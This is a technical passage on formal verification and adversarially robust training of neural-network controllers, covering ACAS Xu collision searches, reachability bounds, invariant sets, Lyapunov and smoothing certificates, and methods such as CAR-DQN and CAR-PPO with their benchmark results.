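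For ACAS Xu, the search found collisions within a minute. The aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed these cases on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the system advises a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but the slow aircraft can't get clear in time. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the system turns it back into that path.

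A third collision involves a boundary created by how the designers encoded an angle, not by the network. A few seconds before impact, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the measured direction to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The physical situation hardly changes, but this input to the network moves across its whole range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause of the collision. A tester who looked for steep transitions in the network alone would miss it. Using the angle's sine and cosine as inputs would remove the jump.

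Random simulation finds some of these failures but gives a misleading picture of where they are. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, and about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. The aircraft was flying no faster than 452 feet per second in any of these collisions, but the backward search found one at 882. When the time to loss of vertical separation also varied, only about one in 14 batches of 1.5 million encounters contained a collision.

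Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system has no collisions when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the cells are half as wide in position and speed. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They also found a collision in the system using the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below that speed range.

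The proof covers only the rounded controller, so it would apply to a real aircraft only if its designers built in the same rounding. The proof also assumes perfect measurements, but rounding puts a boundary at the edge of every cell, where a tiny measurement error can change the advice. To cover errors up to ε, the search would have to keep a state whenever any cell within ε of it gives the required advice, which would enlarge the sets at every step. The collisions do not depend on measurement errors, but they come from an early prototype, so they are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

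### Why bounds on reachable sets grow

Without rounding, a verifier has to bound the controller's actions over whole sets of states. The reachable set after t steps consists of every state the closed loop can be in at that time, given a set of starting states. Every run from those starting states is safe if no reachable set contains a forbidden state. Exact reachable sets usually take too much computation, so verifiers compute larger sets that are certain to contain them.

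If the state starts between 0.5 and 1.5, the clipped controller moves it to between 0.1 and 0.8 in one step. The simplest bound treats the state and the action as independent. Since 1.2x ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 and u from −1 to −0.5, it places the next state between −0.4 and 1.3. The lower limit combines the state 0.5 with the action −1, which the controller applies only when the state is 1 or above. Repeating the calculation adds a new error at each step and amplifies the earlier ones.

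| Step | True set | Bound with state and action independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.8 | −0.4 to 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.16 | −1.48 to 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.004 to 0.032 | −2.78 to 3.35 |
| 4 | 0.0008 to 0.0064 | −4.33 to 5.02 |

After four steps, the true state is within 0.01 of the target, but the bound includes states beyond 5, from which the controller cannot recover. A verifier using this bound could not certify the controller, even though it works.

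One remedy is to keep the action as a function of the state. Between 0.5 and 1.5, linear relaxation gives −x ≤ u ≤ −0.5x − 0.25. Adding 1.2x to every part gives

0.2x ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.7x − 0.25,

which puts the next state between 0.1 and 0.8, the exact answer. The lower line that was best for bounding the action alone, u ≥ −1, would give only −0.4 here. A verifier should therefore choose its lines for their effect on the next state and not on the action.

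*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) does this for linear plants of any dimension. It substitutes two linear bounds on each action into the plant's equation, then finds the extreme next states with a linear program, or with a simple formula when the set of states has a suitable shape. The calculation uses the worst measurement error within stated limits, so the result also holds when an attacker chooses errors within those limits. In the example, an error of up to 0.1 lowers the smallest possible next state from 0.1 to 0 and leaves the largest at 0.8.

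The other remedy is to split the set of starts and bound each part separately. With state and action still treated as independent, splitting the range from 0.5 to 1.5 in half gives an overall bound of −0.4 to 0.8. With N ≥ 2 equal parts, the bound is 0.1 − 1/N to 0.8, so ten parts give 0 to 0.8 and a hundred give 0.09 to 0.8.

Everett and colleagues compared both remedies on a point mass moving along a line. Its state is its position and velocity, and a small network that imitates an MPC controller steers it. The error in the table measures how far the computed sets exceed the true ones. Semidefinite programming is a slower form of optimisation that gives tighter bounds.

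| Network and plant | Method | Starts split | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Linear bounds | No | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Separate | Intervals, guided by simulation | Yes | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Together | Linear programming | No | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Together | Linear programming | 16 parts | 0.263 | 34 |
| Together | Semidefinite programming | No | 42.57 | 207 |
| Together | Semidefinite programming | Yes | 670.26 | 12 |

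Analysing the network and the plant together reduced the error about 400-fold without taking longer. Splitting then reduced it by another factor of nearly 50 with a quarter of a second of computation. But splitting takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each variable into four gives 16 parts for two variables and 4,096 for six. Everett and colleagues also applied their method to a system with 270 states, where splitting every variable would be impossible.

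A backward search that uses bounds must overestimate the set of states that can reach an obstacle, so that every state outside it is certainly safe, and underestimate the set of states that reach a goal, so that every state inside it certainly gets there. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) compute sets for obstacles in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*. They found that splitting the set of possible previous states improves the bounds only up to a point. Splitting tightens the bounds on the action at the current step, but the bounds at the later steps before the obstacle must still hold over the whole set at once.

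Splitting the obstacle keeps those later sets small. On the point mass over five steps, Rober and colleagues reached the limit when they split the previous states into 144 parts and left the obstacle whole. When they split the obstacle into 16 parts, and the previous states into nine parts for each, the error approached zero. By their formula, both arrangements require 2,880 linear programs.

### Sets that no sequence of errors can leave

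Reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps, while an invariant set covers any number. If every step from a state in the set ends in the set, whatever the attacker does, then a run that starts in the set can't leave it.

With observation errors of up to ε, the closed loop of the clipped controller is

x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(x + δ), |δ| ≤ ε,

where clip limits its argument to the range from −1 to 1. Consider the interval from −r to r. The attacker produces the largest next state by making the observation as low as possible, which gives 1.2x − clip(x − ε). This expression always increases with x, so its largest value over the interval is at x = r. The run therefore stays below r if

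1.2r − clip(r − ε) ≤ r, or clip(r − ε) ≥ 0.2r.

By symmetry, the same condition keeps the run above −r. If the action is below its limit of 1, the condition becomes r − ε ≥ 0.2r, so r must be at least 1.25ε. At the limit, it becomes 1 ≥ 0.2r, so r can be at most 5. Every interval from −r to r with r between 1.25ε and 5 is therefore invariant. With ε = 0.1, a run that starts within 0.125 of zero stays there, and one that starts within 5 never goes beyond 5.

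No such interval exists once ε exceeds 4, because 1.25ε is then larger than 5. The attacker can then make the state grow from any positive value by always lowering the observation by ε, so no bounded set is safe. The largest tolerable error is almost as large as the largest state from which the controller recovers, because the controller applies its full action over most of the range and an error matters only if it moves the observation below 1.

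The same reasoning works for a controller that jumps between actions. For the two-action controller, an attacker can trigger the wrong action only while the state is within ε of zero, and the next state is then at most 1 + 1.2ε from zero. Every interval from −r to r with r between 1 + 1.2ε and 5 is therefore invariant, which gives the limit of 1.12 for ε = 0.1. The flawed controller has smaller invariant intervals because they must exclude states from which the attacker can shift the observation into the band near 3.52. With ε = 0.1, the interval from −3.4 to 3.4 is invariant, but the interval from −3.5 to 3.5 is not. The calculation thus excludes the states that the harmful boundary makes unsafe but keeps the harmless boundary at zero inside the safe set.

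### A certificate for a network under persistent attack

The worst case is harder to write down for a trained network. *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2020) presents a method that combines bound propagation with classical control theory. The paper also includes their resonance attack on a pole-balancing network.

The method looks for a limit on the observation and a limit on the action that guarantee each other. Bound propagation must prove that the action stays within its limit as long as the observation does. The plant's equations must prove that the observation stays within its limit as long as the action does, whatever errors the attacker adds. Neither limit can then be broken first, so both always hold. The search starts with a small limit on the observation, calculates how far the loop could move the observation,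 and tries again with that larger value. It stops when the limits guarantee each other or exceed what the task allows.

If the plant is unstable on its own, limiting the action does not guarantee that the state stays bounded. Wang and colleagues therefore split the policy into a linear part, which stabilises the plant, and a remainder, which they treat as an extra disturbance.

For the clipped controller, this method certifies errors only up to 0.44, although the true limit is 4. The controller's linear part is −y, where y is the observation, and the remainder is y − clip(y), which is zero while y stays between −1 and 1. Without the remainder, errors of up to ε keep the state within 1.25ε and the observation within 2.25ε. If 2.25ε is at most 1, the remainder stays zero and these bounds also hold for the full controller, which gives the limit of 0.44. Choosing a different linear part raises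 it to about 0.53 at best. The gap arises because the method assumes the remainder can act in the worst direction at every step, although in the real loop it depends on the state. A failed certificate is therefore poor evidence that the controller is weak.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a linear model of a pole on a cart, with errors in the pole's measured angle. They compared it with a traditional certificate based on the policy's Lipschitz constant. The traditional method could certify errors of at most 0.014 degrees, however far the pole could lean. When the pole could lean by up to 0.7 degrees, the new method certified errors 5.3 times as large, or about 0.074 degrees. They estimated the Lipschitz constant from samples, which can only underestimate it, so the comparison favoured the traditional method.

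For errors of 0.07 degrees, the true worst-case lean is between 0.44 degrees, which the attack achieved, and the certified bound of 0.7 degrees. Both angles are tiny. The certificate guarantees that the angle stays bounded, but not that it settles at zero.

The method doesn't need a continuous policy, because it uses only bounds on the action. Wang and colleagues also certified a version of the network with its output rounded to discrete levels, which has no Lipschitz constant. They could replace the plant's equations with a model learned from data, as long as they had a bound on the model's error. With data from 100 short simulated runs, the certified errors came very close to those for the true equations.

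Many of the networks they trained earned a perfect reward over the training period but became unstable in longer simulations, so they changed the reward to get a more stable policy. The usual tests can therefore miss instability.

### Finding the right shape

An invariant set for a network can have an awkward shape. Suppose a loop with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees around the target at every step and shrinks its distance from the target by a tenth. Every disc centered on the target is invariant, but no rectangle aligned with the axes is, because the rotation carries its corners outside. Such rectangles are convenient for verifiers because they need only a lower and an upper limit for each variable.

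In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) train a second, invertible network to change the coordinates, so each point in the new coordinates corresponds to exactly one state. They fix a cube in the new coordinates and train the network until simulated runs that start in the cube stay in it. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks whether one step of the loop, written in the new coordinates, maps the whole cube into itself. If it does, the curved region that corresponds to the cube is an invariant set of the original loop.

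The method found a proven set for all 45 controllers that Song and colleagues tested. The controllers balance a pendulum (two state variables), balance a pole on a cart (four) or fly a simplified aircraft that can hover (six). For comparison, they also ran a method that normally trains the controller and its proof together, but kept the controller fixed. The second method found no sets, though it was not designed for fixed controllers. It also took considerably longer on the pendulum and the pole.

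For the aircraft, the volume of the invariant sets was at most 0.025% of the region that the domain experts had asked for, so the proof covers few starting states. The definition of an invariant set in this work also does not account for observation errors. To cover an attacker, the verifier would have to include the error as an additional input and prove that the cube maps into itself for every error within the budget.

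### Lyapunov certificates

An invariant set guarantees that a run starting inside it stays there, but not that the run approaches the target. A Lyapunov function guarantees both. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. If V decreases everywhere in the region where it is below some level c, no run that starts in this region can leave it, and every such run approaches the target.

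For the clipped controller, V can be |x|. Without errors, one step changes V by −0.8|x| when |x| is at most 1 and by 0.2|x| − 1 when it is larger. This change is negative for every nonzero state strictly between −5 and 5, so the certificate covers the whole range from which the controller recovers.

For a trained policy, V is often a second network. The verifier joins the controller, the plant and V into one large network whose output is the change in V, and uses branch and bound to prove that this output is negative throughout the region. The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks of the 2026 verification competition have a similar form. The check is difficult close to the target, where the change in V is almost zero, so verifiers leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and prove only that runs reach that neighbourhood. It is also difficult at the edge of the region, where the margin shrinks.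 In the clipped controller, a verifier that splits the range into cells and uses interval bounds needs cells narrower than 0.02 at a state of 4.9 and narrower than 0.002 at 4.99. Extending a certificate to the true edge of recovery may therefore take more computation than certifying the rest of the region.

A standard Lyapunov certificate assumes correct observations. If the attacker can shift the clipped controller's observation by up to ε, for ε below 4, V still decreases at every state whose absolute value is between 1.25ε and 5, but it may increase closer to zero. The certificate then proves that every run that starts in that range approaches the interval from −1.25ε to 1.25ε, the smallest invariant interval found above.

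A decision boundary at the target has a similar effect even without errors. From 0.01, the two-action controller moves the state to −0.988, increasing |x| almost a hundredfold. The value of |x| decreases only when it is above about 0.45, so a certificate that requires it to decrease everywhere fails. A tester can still prove that the state ends up between −1 and 1 and stays there, which may be enough for the task.

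### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

All these methods need equations for the plant, and most become impractical when the policy works from images. Randomised smoothing avoids both difficulties by certifying a version of the controller that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation before choosing its action. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's errors, the noisy observations have almost the same distribution with and without an attack, so the distribution of results cannot differ much either.

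Let p be the probability that the noisy controller completes a run without an attack. Let B be the Euclidean length of all the attacker's errors in the run taken together, that is, the square root of the sum of their squares over every step and every input. Under attack, the probability of success is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a sequence of errors fixed in advance, this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, since the attack only shifts a bell curve by B/σ standard deviations. For an attacker who adapts to the run, it follows from the adaptive version of the lemma in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

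A tester estimates p by running the noisy controller in a simulator. If 1,000 runs all succeed, the tester can be 99% confident that p is at least 0.9954. Suppose the controller has one input, σ is 0.1 and the attacker can shift each observation by 0.01. Over 100 steps, B is 0.1 and the guaranteed probability of success is about 95%. Over 900 steps, B is 0.3 and the guarantee falls to about 35%. The guarantee from an invariant set does not depend on the length of the run.

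The total error grows with the number of inputs as well as the number of steps. An attacker who changes each of an Atari policy's 28,224 inputs by 0.001 produces an error of length 0.168 per frame, or 1.68 over 100 frames. Keeping B/σ at 1 would then require noise with a standard deviation of 1.68. The whole brightness range is only 1, so this noise would make the game hardly recognisable. Smoothing therefore works better against an attacker who changes a few frames or pixels than against one who changes everything slightly.

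The guarantee covers the noisy controller, not the original, and only for starting states drawn the same way as in the test. Noise can also make a controller perform worse from starting states near a forced decision boundary, as in the steering example. If p is already low for those states, the formula also gives a low guarantee.

A simpler form of smoothing certifies one step at a time. If the noisy controller chooses some action with probability 0.9, that action stays the most probable one for every error shorter than about 1.28σ. Like other single-step certificates, this one does not account for the plant's dynamics.

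### Why no method can settle every case

For some closed loops, no method can decide whether a run will ever reach a forbidden state, because a closed loop can act as a computer. If the plant only stores the controller's output, x⁺ = u, a ReLU network receives its own last output at every step. One number can store a list of zeros and ones as base-4 digits after the point, with 1 standing for a zero and 3 for a one. The list "one, zero" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125.

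Let q be the stored number. Limiting 4q − 2 to the range from 0 to 1 gives the first entry t, which is 1 here. The network removes t by computing 4q − 2t − 1, which gives 0.25, the code for the list "zero". It adds a new entry d at the front by computing q/4 + (2d + 1)/4. These formulas are continuous and piecewise-affine, so a ReLU network can compute them exactly. With two such lists and a few more numbers to record the current instruction, the loop can run any computer program.

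If the forbidden states are those in which the program has stopped, a method that always decided whether the loop reaches a forbidden state would also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A search for an invariant set or a Lyapunov function may therefore never finish, so a tester has to set a time limit and record "unknown" if the search reaches it.

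The difficulty disappears if the number of steps is fixed. A verifier can then copy the network and a linear plant once for each step, join the copies into one large ReLU network and analyse it exactly, but the number of undecided units grows with each copy. The argument also depends on exact real numbers. An observation error of 0.001 would make the list unreliable from about the fifth entry on. A digital controller with a digital model of the plant has only finitely many states, so a complete search would in theory always finish. Bak and Tran use this fact to prove that repeatedly halving the cells ends with either a safe rounded controller or a real collision. But the five measurements of ACAS Xu, stored as 32-bit numbers, have about 10⁴⁸ combinations. When the search finishes in practice, it is because a failure occupies a region large enough for a coarse grid to find, or because the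 rounded controller is safe.

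## Training controllers to withstand perturbations

Robust training can make a controller less fragile near its decision boundaries, and the methods differ mainly in how they alter those boundaries. Penalizing changes in the action widens the margins around a boundary, training against an attacker moves the boundary, and limiting the policy's steepness makes the action change more gradually across it.

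### Penalties that widen margins

For policies that output action probabilities, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_ordinary + κ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ)).

The sum runs over the visited states, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is large at states where some allowed false observation ŝ changes the policy's choice. RADIAL, a similar method, uses interval propagation to compute bounds on each action's score over all perturbations within the budget. For DQN policies, it penalises overlap between the bounds of the chosen action and those of the other actions.

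Such penalties help remove faults that ordinary training rarely samples, such as the flawed controller's narrow faulty band. With a budget of 0.1, the penalty applies at every state from which an attacker can reach the band, so about 2.1% of samples, instead of 0.1%, contribute to removing it.

The penalty works only if training accounts for the harmful observation. PGD can miss it, as it does from 3.44, and then the penalty is too small. Bound propagation always includes it, but if the limits are too wide, training also penalises harmless states. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on DQN policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty and a budget of 1/255 of the brightness range. In the game BankHeist, the policy trained with PGD scored 1,249 without an attack and 36 under a PGD attack with three times the training budget. The policy trained with bounds scored 1,236 without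 an attack and 1,209 under the same attack.

A penalty cannot widen the margin at a boundary that the task requires. Near such a boundary, a policy can reduce the penalty only by making its action probabilities similar on both sides. In the steering example, the policy would then choose left and right about equally often in front of the centre of the wall, and the vehicle would zigzag towards the wall.

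### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training looks for the policy with the highest value under its own strongest attacker:

max over π of min over ν of V(s; π, ν),

where ν is the attacker's rule for choosing false observations. The simplest version adds attacked observations to the training data, which according to Li and colleagues gave only limited robustness in Atari games. A more demanding version trains a learned adversary against a frozen policy, then trains the policy against the frozen adversary, and repeats. WocaR, a third method, instead estimates the worst value that an attacker could force and trains the policy on that estimate together with the ordinary one.

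Training a controller against perturbations can move its decision boundary. Suppose a vehicle needs 0.5 metres to stop before an edge and receives more reward the closer it stops. Without observation errors, the best rule is to brake at an observed distance of 0.5 metres. An attacker who adds 0.1 metres to every reading delays braking until the true distance is 0.4 metres, and the vehicle goes over the edge. Training against this attacker moves the boundary to 0.6 metres. The vehicle is now safe, but without an attack it stops 0.1 metres earlier than necessary.

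### Limits that flatten transitions

A Lipschitz limit of L prevents any score from changing by more than L per unit change in the observation. The gap h between two scores can then change by at most 2L per unit, so the margin is at least h/(2L). In the flawed controller, the spike lowers a score by 10.5 over a distance of 0.015, which is enough to reverse a gap of about 7 and create the band. With L = 1, the score could fall by only 0.015 over that distance, so the band could not exist.

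One way to enforce the limit is to build the network from layers that cannot exceed it. Li and colleagues describe a DQN-style policy built this way, using a design called SortNet, which needs less training against attackers. They do not include it in their experiments, so its returns cannot be compared with those of the other methods below.

A limit that is too strict can harm the closed loop. Let the controller be u = −kx for the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with actions between −1 and 1 as before. The table shows the effect of decreasing the gain k when the observation error is at most 0.1.

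| Gain k | Largest change in the action | Largest state under a persistent attack, starting at 0 | Steps to shrink from 1 to below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | no limit | never |

The smoother controllers react less to each false observation, but they also correct the resulting deviations more slowly. A tester who measured only changes in the action would rank the controller with k = 0.2 as the most robust, although it never corrects a deviation, even without an attack. Penalties on changes in the action have the same problem because they also lower the gain.

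### When the best policy is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness need not reduce return. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A best action in s is one with the highest Q*, and a tie is a state with more than one best action.

Suppose the attacker can only present observations that have the same best action as the true state. The policy that is optimal without an attacker then chooses the best action whatever the attacker presents, so its return under attack equals its ordinary return. No policy can have a higher return under attack than the best return without one, so the ordinary optimal policy is also an optimal robust policy.

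The argument has to exclude every state that has a neighbour within ε with a different best action. Li and colleagues show that each of these states is at most ε from a point where actions tie for best or Q* is discontinuous. On the straight line from the state to its neighbour, there is a first point where the best action changes. If Q* were continuous at that point and there were no tie, the same action would be best at all nearby points, so the best action could not change there.

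Li and colleagues say that ties and discontinuities are rare in complex tasks, so there should be few excluded states. The 2024 paper assumes there are none. The 2025 paper instead restricts the attacker to observations with the same best action, and argues that this hardly differs from the unrestricted problem.

### Testing the argument

Li and colleagues estimate that the volume of the excluded states is proportional to εᵈ, where d is the number of state variables. They prove this for a continuous Q* with finitely many ties, or states with more than one best action. But with two or more variables, finitely many points cannot divide a connected state space. If the best action changes anywhere, the ties must form a surface between the regions, and the volume within ε of a surface is proportional to ε. With ten variables and ε = 0.01, the volume therefore scales with ε = 10⁻² rather than εᵈ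 = 10⁻²⁰. The 2024 paper makes an even more restrictive assumption, that no state has a neighbour with a different best action. In a connected state space, this means the same action is best everywhere, so the task requires no decisions.

When a policy's input has many dimensions, a large share of the input space can lie near even a single decision boundary. The games in these experiments give the policy 7,056 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Suppose that a flat boundary passes through the mid-grey image and gives every pixel the same weight, and that the pixel values are random and independent. A max-norm error of 1/255 is then enough to move about three quarters of all images to the boundary. If the boundary depends on a single pixel, the share is 0.8%.

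The volume of the excluded states also does not reflect how often runs pass through them. In the braking example, the excluded states lie between 0.4 and 0.6 metres from the edge, and every run towards the edge passes through them. The restricted attacker is not allowed to report a distance of 0.6 metres when the true distance is 0.5, but this is the attack that sends the vehicle over the edge.

An attacker can even keep a run within the excluded states. In the steering example with a budget of 0.04, the attacker can hold the vehicle in front of the wall from any start within 0.04 of the centre. This range covers 4% of the starts between −1 and 1, but it covers every start if the vehicle always approaches the middle of the wall. With six steps left, the vehicle must go left at 0.02 and right at −0.02 to avoid a collision. A real attacker would swap these two observations and cause a collision,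 but the restricted attacker is no longer allowed to, so the vehicle escapes.

Li and colleagues support their claim with frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the attack does not change the correct move. This is good evidence for such games, because a faint change in brightness does not move the objects in the game. It applies poorly to a controller that reads a position or distance directly, because an error in that reading changes the quantity on which the decision depends.

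### The infinity-error objective

Ordinary training fails to produce robust policies, even if the ordinary optimal policy it aims for is robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way it measures error. DQN minimises an average error, which can hide narrow flaws. Suppose a learned score function is correct except in bands 0.0001 wide, spaced 0.2 apart. The bands cover 0.05% of the states, so the average error is tiny, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reach a band from any state.

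If the learned scores differ from the optimal action values Q* by at most δ in every state, the policy can choose a wrong action only where that action's Q* value is within 2δ of the best action's.

Training cannot measure the distance to Q*, because Q* is unknown. It can measure the Bellman error, the difference between a score Q(s, a) and the estimate r + γ max Q(s′, a′) that the next state provides. Write TQ for the function of these estimates and ‖·‖ for the largest absolute value over all states and actions. Q* satisfies TQ* = Q*, and T shrinks the largest difference between two functions at least by the factor γ, so

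‖Q − Q*‖ ≤ ‖Q − TQ‖ + ‖TQ − TQ*‖ ≤ ‖Q − TQ‖ + γ‖Q − Q*‖,

and therefore ‖Q − Q*‖ ≤ ‖Q − TQ‖/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the largest error in the scores is at most 100 times the largest Bellman error. To guarantee the right action wherever it leads by 1, the largest Bellman error must be below 0.005.

Nobody can compute the largest error over all states, so the training method CAR-DQN approximates it. For each recorded step i, from state sᵢ to s′ᵢ with action aᵢ and reward rᵢ, it finds the worst error within the budget,

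eᵢ = max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of |rᵢ + γ max Q(s′ᵢ, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ)|,

and minimises Σ αᵢeᵢ over a batch of steps. The weights αᵢ are proportional to exp(eᵢ/λ) and add up to 1. A small λ puts almost all the weight on the worst step in the batch, and a large λ approaches a plain average. CAR-PPO weights the steps in the same way and, at each one, uses the false observation that lowers PPO's own objective the most.

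Near a boundary that the task requires, this loss cannot reach zero. In the steering example with six steps left, suppose clearing the wall is worth 1 and hitting it 0. From 0.02, going left is worth 1 and going right 0, and from −0.02 the values are reversed. The allowed perturbations can make either state read as 0, so the loss pulls each action's score at that observation towards both 0 and 1. The best compromise is 0.5 for both actions, so the scores there don't determine which way to steer.

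### Returns with and without attack

Li and colleagues compared these methods on four Atari games. All the policies in the table except the ordinary DQN policy used bound propagation and trained with a budget of 1/255. The scores are averages over 50 games, and the attack is PGD with ten steps.

| Training | BankHeist, no attack | BankHeist, 3/255 | RoadRunner, no attack | RoadRunner, 1/255 | RoadRunner, 3/255 |
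|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,317 | 0 | 41,492 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 1,236 | 1,209 | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 |
| RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,346 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 |
| WocaR | 1,315 | 1,323 | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 |
| CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,332 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 |

Every robust method withstood the attack it had trained for. In RoadRunner, CAR-DQN was ahead at that attack budget, but RADIAL did much better at three times the budget. The robust policies started from a trained DQN policy and trained for another 4.5 million steps, so some of their advantage without an attack may come from the extra training. The game experiments used only attacks that make the preferred action less likely, not learned adversaries.

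In RoadRunner, most of CAR-DQN's gain in robustness comes from searching the neighbourhood of each state, and less from focusing on the worst states. Under PGD, a policy trained on the ordinary average error scored 0. Training on the worst false observation for each step, with a plain average over the steps, raised the score to 36,760. Weighting the steps with λ = 1 raised it further to 48,230, while using only the worst step in each batch gave 24,540. Li and colleagues attribute this last score to wasting the other samples. Another possible reason is that steps near a required boundary keep a large error that training cannot remove, so training would repeatedly focus on them.

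The next table shows the average return for simulated robots without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six attacks, two of them learned adversaries. The max-norm budgets were 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two robots.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,622 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
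| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| CAR-PPO, with PGD | 3,711 / 1,652 | 4,755 / 4,303 | 5,053 / 4,860 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

Under attack, CAR-PPO lost almost none of its return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but it lost 55% on Hopper and 38% on Ant. The Walker2d result is sensitive to λ. The worst return was 4,303 for λ = 100, but 1,098 for λ = 10 and 1,362 for λ = 1,000, and neither of these is much better than the result with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The theory does little to explain these results, because it assumes a finite set of actions and these robots have continuous ones.

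### What robust training can cost

Results in robot learning have been less encouraging. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argue from theory and experiments that adversarial training causes three kinds of error in neural controllers, which they call transient, systematic and conditional. In a 2022 follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner and other colleagues tested newer training methods on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. These improved the trade-off somewhat, but the loss in ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

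These findings are compatible with the results in games. Robustness does not reduce performance where errors within the budget leave the best action unchanged, as faint pixel changes in Pong do. It does reduce performance where the best action depends closely on the measured quantity, as in the braking example, or where the plant needs a high gain. Before training, an engineer can estimate which case applies by checking how much the best action changes when the observation changes by ε, for instance in an existing controller.

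### Controllers trained for verification

Robust training does not prove anything about the resulting policy. CAR-DQN trained with PGD scored 1,243 in BankHeist under attack, close to its 1,307 without an attack, but bound propagation could not certify its action in any frame. When the training used bounds, bound propagation certified the action in 97% of frames. Policies are therefore often easiest to verify when their training took the verifier into account.

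In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues fix the controller's pieces before training by dividing the state space into a grid of boxes. A network takes a box's limits as input and returns the coefficients of one affine rule, which applies to every state in that box. After training, they run the network once per box and give the resulting rules to the verifier, which no longer has to approximate a network.

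A tester then knows where every boundary is, but the action can jump at the border between two boxes because their rules may not match there. Tian and colleagues print the coefficients of a controller with two state variables and four boxes. Its largest jump is 0.24, where the action is about −4. An error of 0.1 in both variables can change the action by 0.38 within a single box, so the jumps add to this controller's sensitivity but are not its main source.

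Verification was up to 438 times faster than for ordinary networks. The largest speedup was on a system with three state variables and a network with four layers of 200 units. The tool Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds on one processor core to verify this system, while the controller with boxes took 3.3 seconds. Polar took 157 seconds on the same network, so the speedup over Polar was 48-fold. For ReLU networks, the speedup over Polar ranged from 1.4-fold to 33-fold.

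The largest system Tian and colleagues tested was a quadrotor with 12 state variables. They bounded its reachable sets over 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while the other tools ran out of time after two steps. But the quadrotor's controller has only one box, so it is a single affine rule without boundaries. The proofs cover sets of starting states but assume correct observations. In tests with random noise on the observations, the return fell about as fast as it did for ordinary networks. Tian and colleagues did not test adversarially chosen errors.

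*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) keeps an ordinary network and includes the verifier in the training loop. At each training step, it uses linear relaxation to compute a box around the states that the closed loop can reach at each time step. The loss sums the boxes' distance from the goal, their overlap with obstacles, their volume, and how much they still change between time steps late in the trajectory. Gradient descent can reduce these terms directly because the limits of the boxes are differentiable functions of the network's weights.

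Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for a simulated wheeled vehicle, one with a large weight on the volume term and one with a small weight. The two vehicles behaved almost identically, but the computed boxes were much tighter with the large weight. Another controller, with three hidden layers, reached its goal in 24 steps with every box clear of the obstacles. In a further test, the term for late changes produced a box that contained the next one, so the first box was an invariant set. The method also worked for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables over 20 steps.

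These proofs allow for uncertainty in the starting state but assume correct observations. The method also discourages controllers that split the starting states into two groups. In the steering example, the jumping rule sends every vehicle that starts between −0.04 and 0.04 safely past the wall. But a single box that contains both groups also contains the wall between them, so the obstacle term would penalise this rule. Training would favour the constant rule u = 1, which avoids this penalty. For a task that requires vehicles to pass on both sides, the engineer would have to train a separate controller for each group of starting states.

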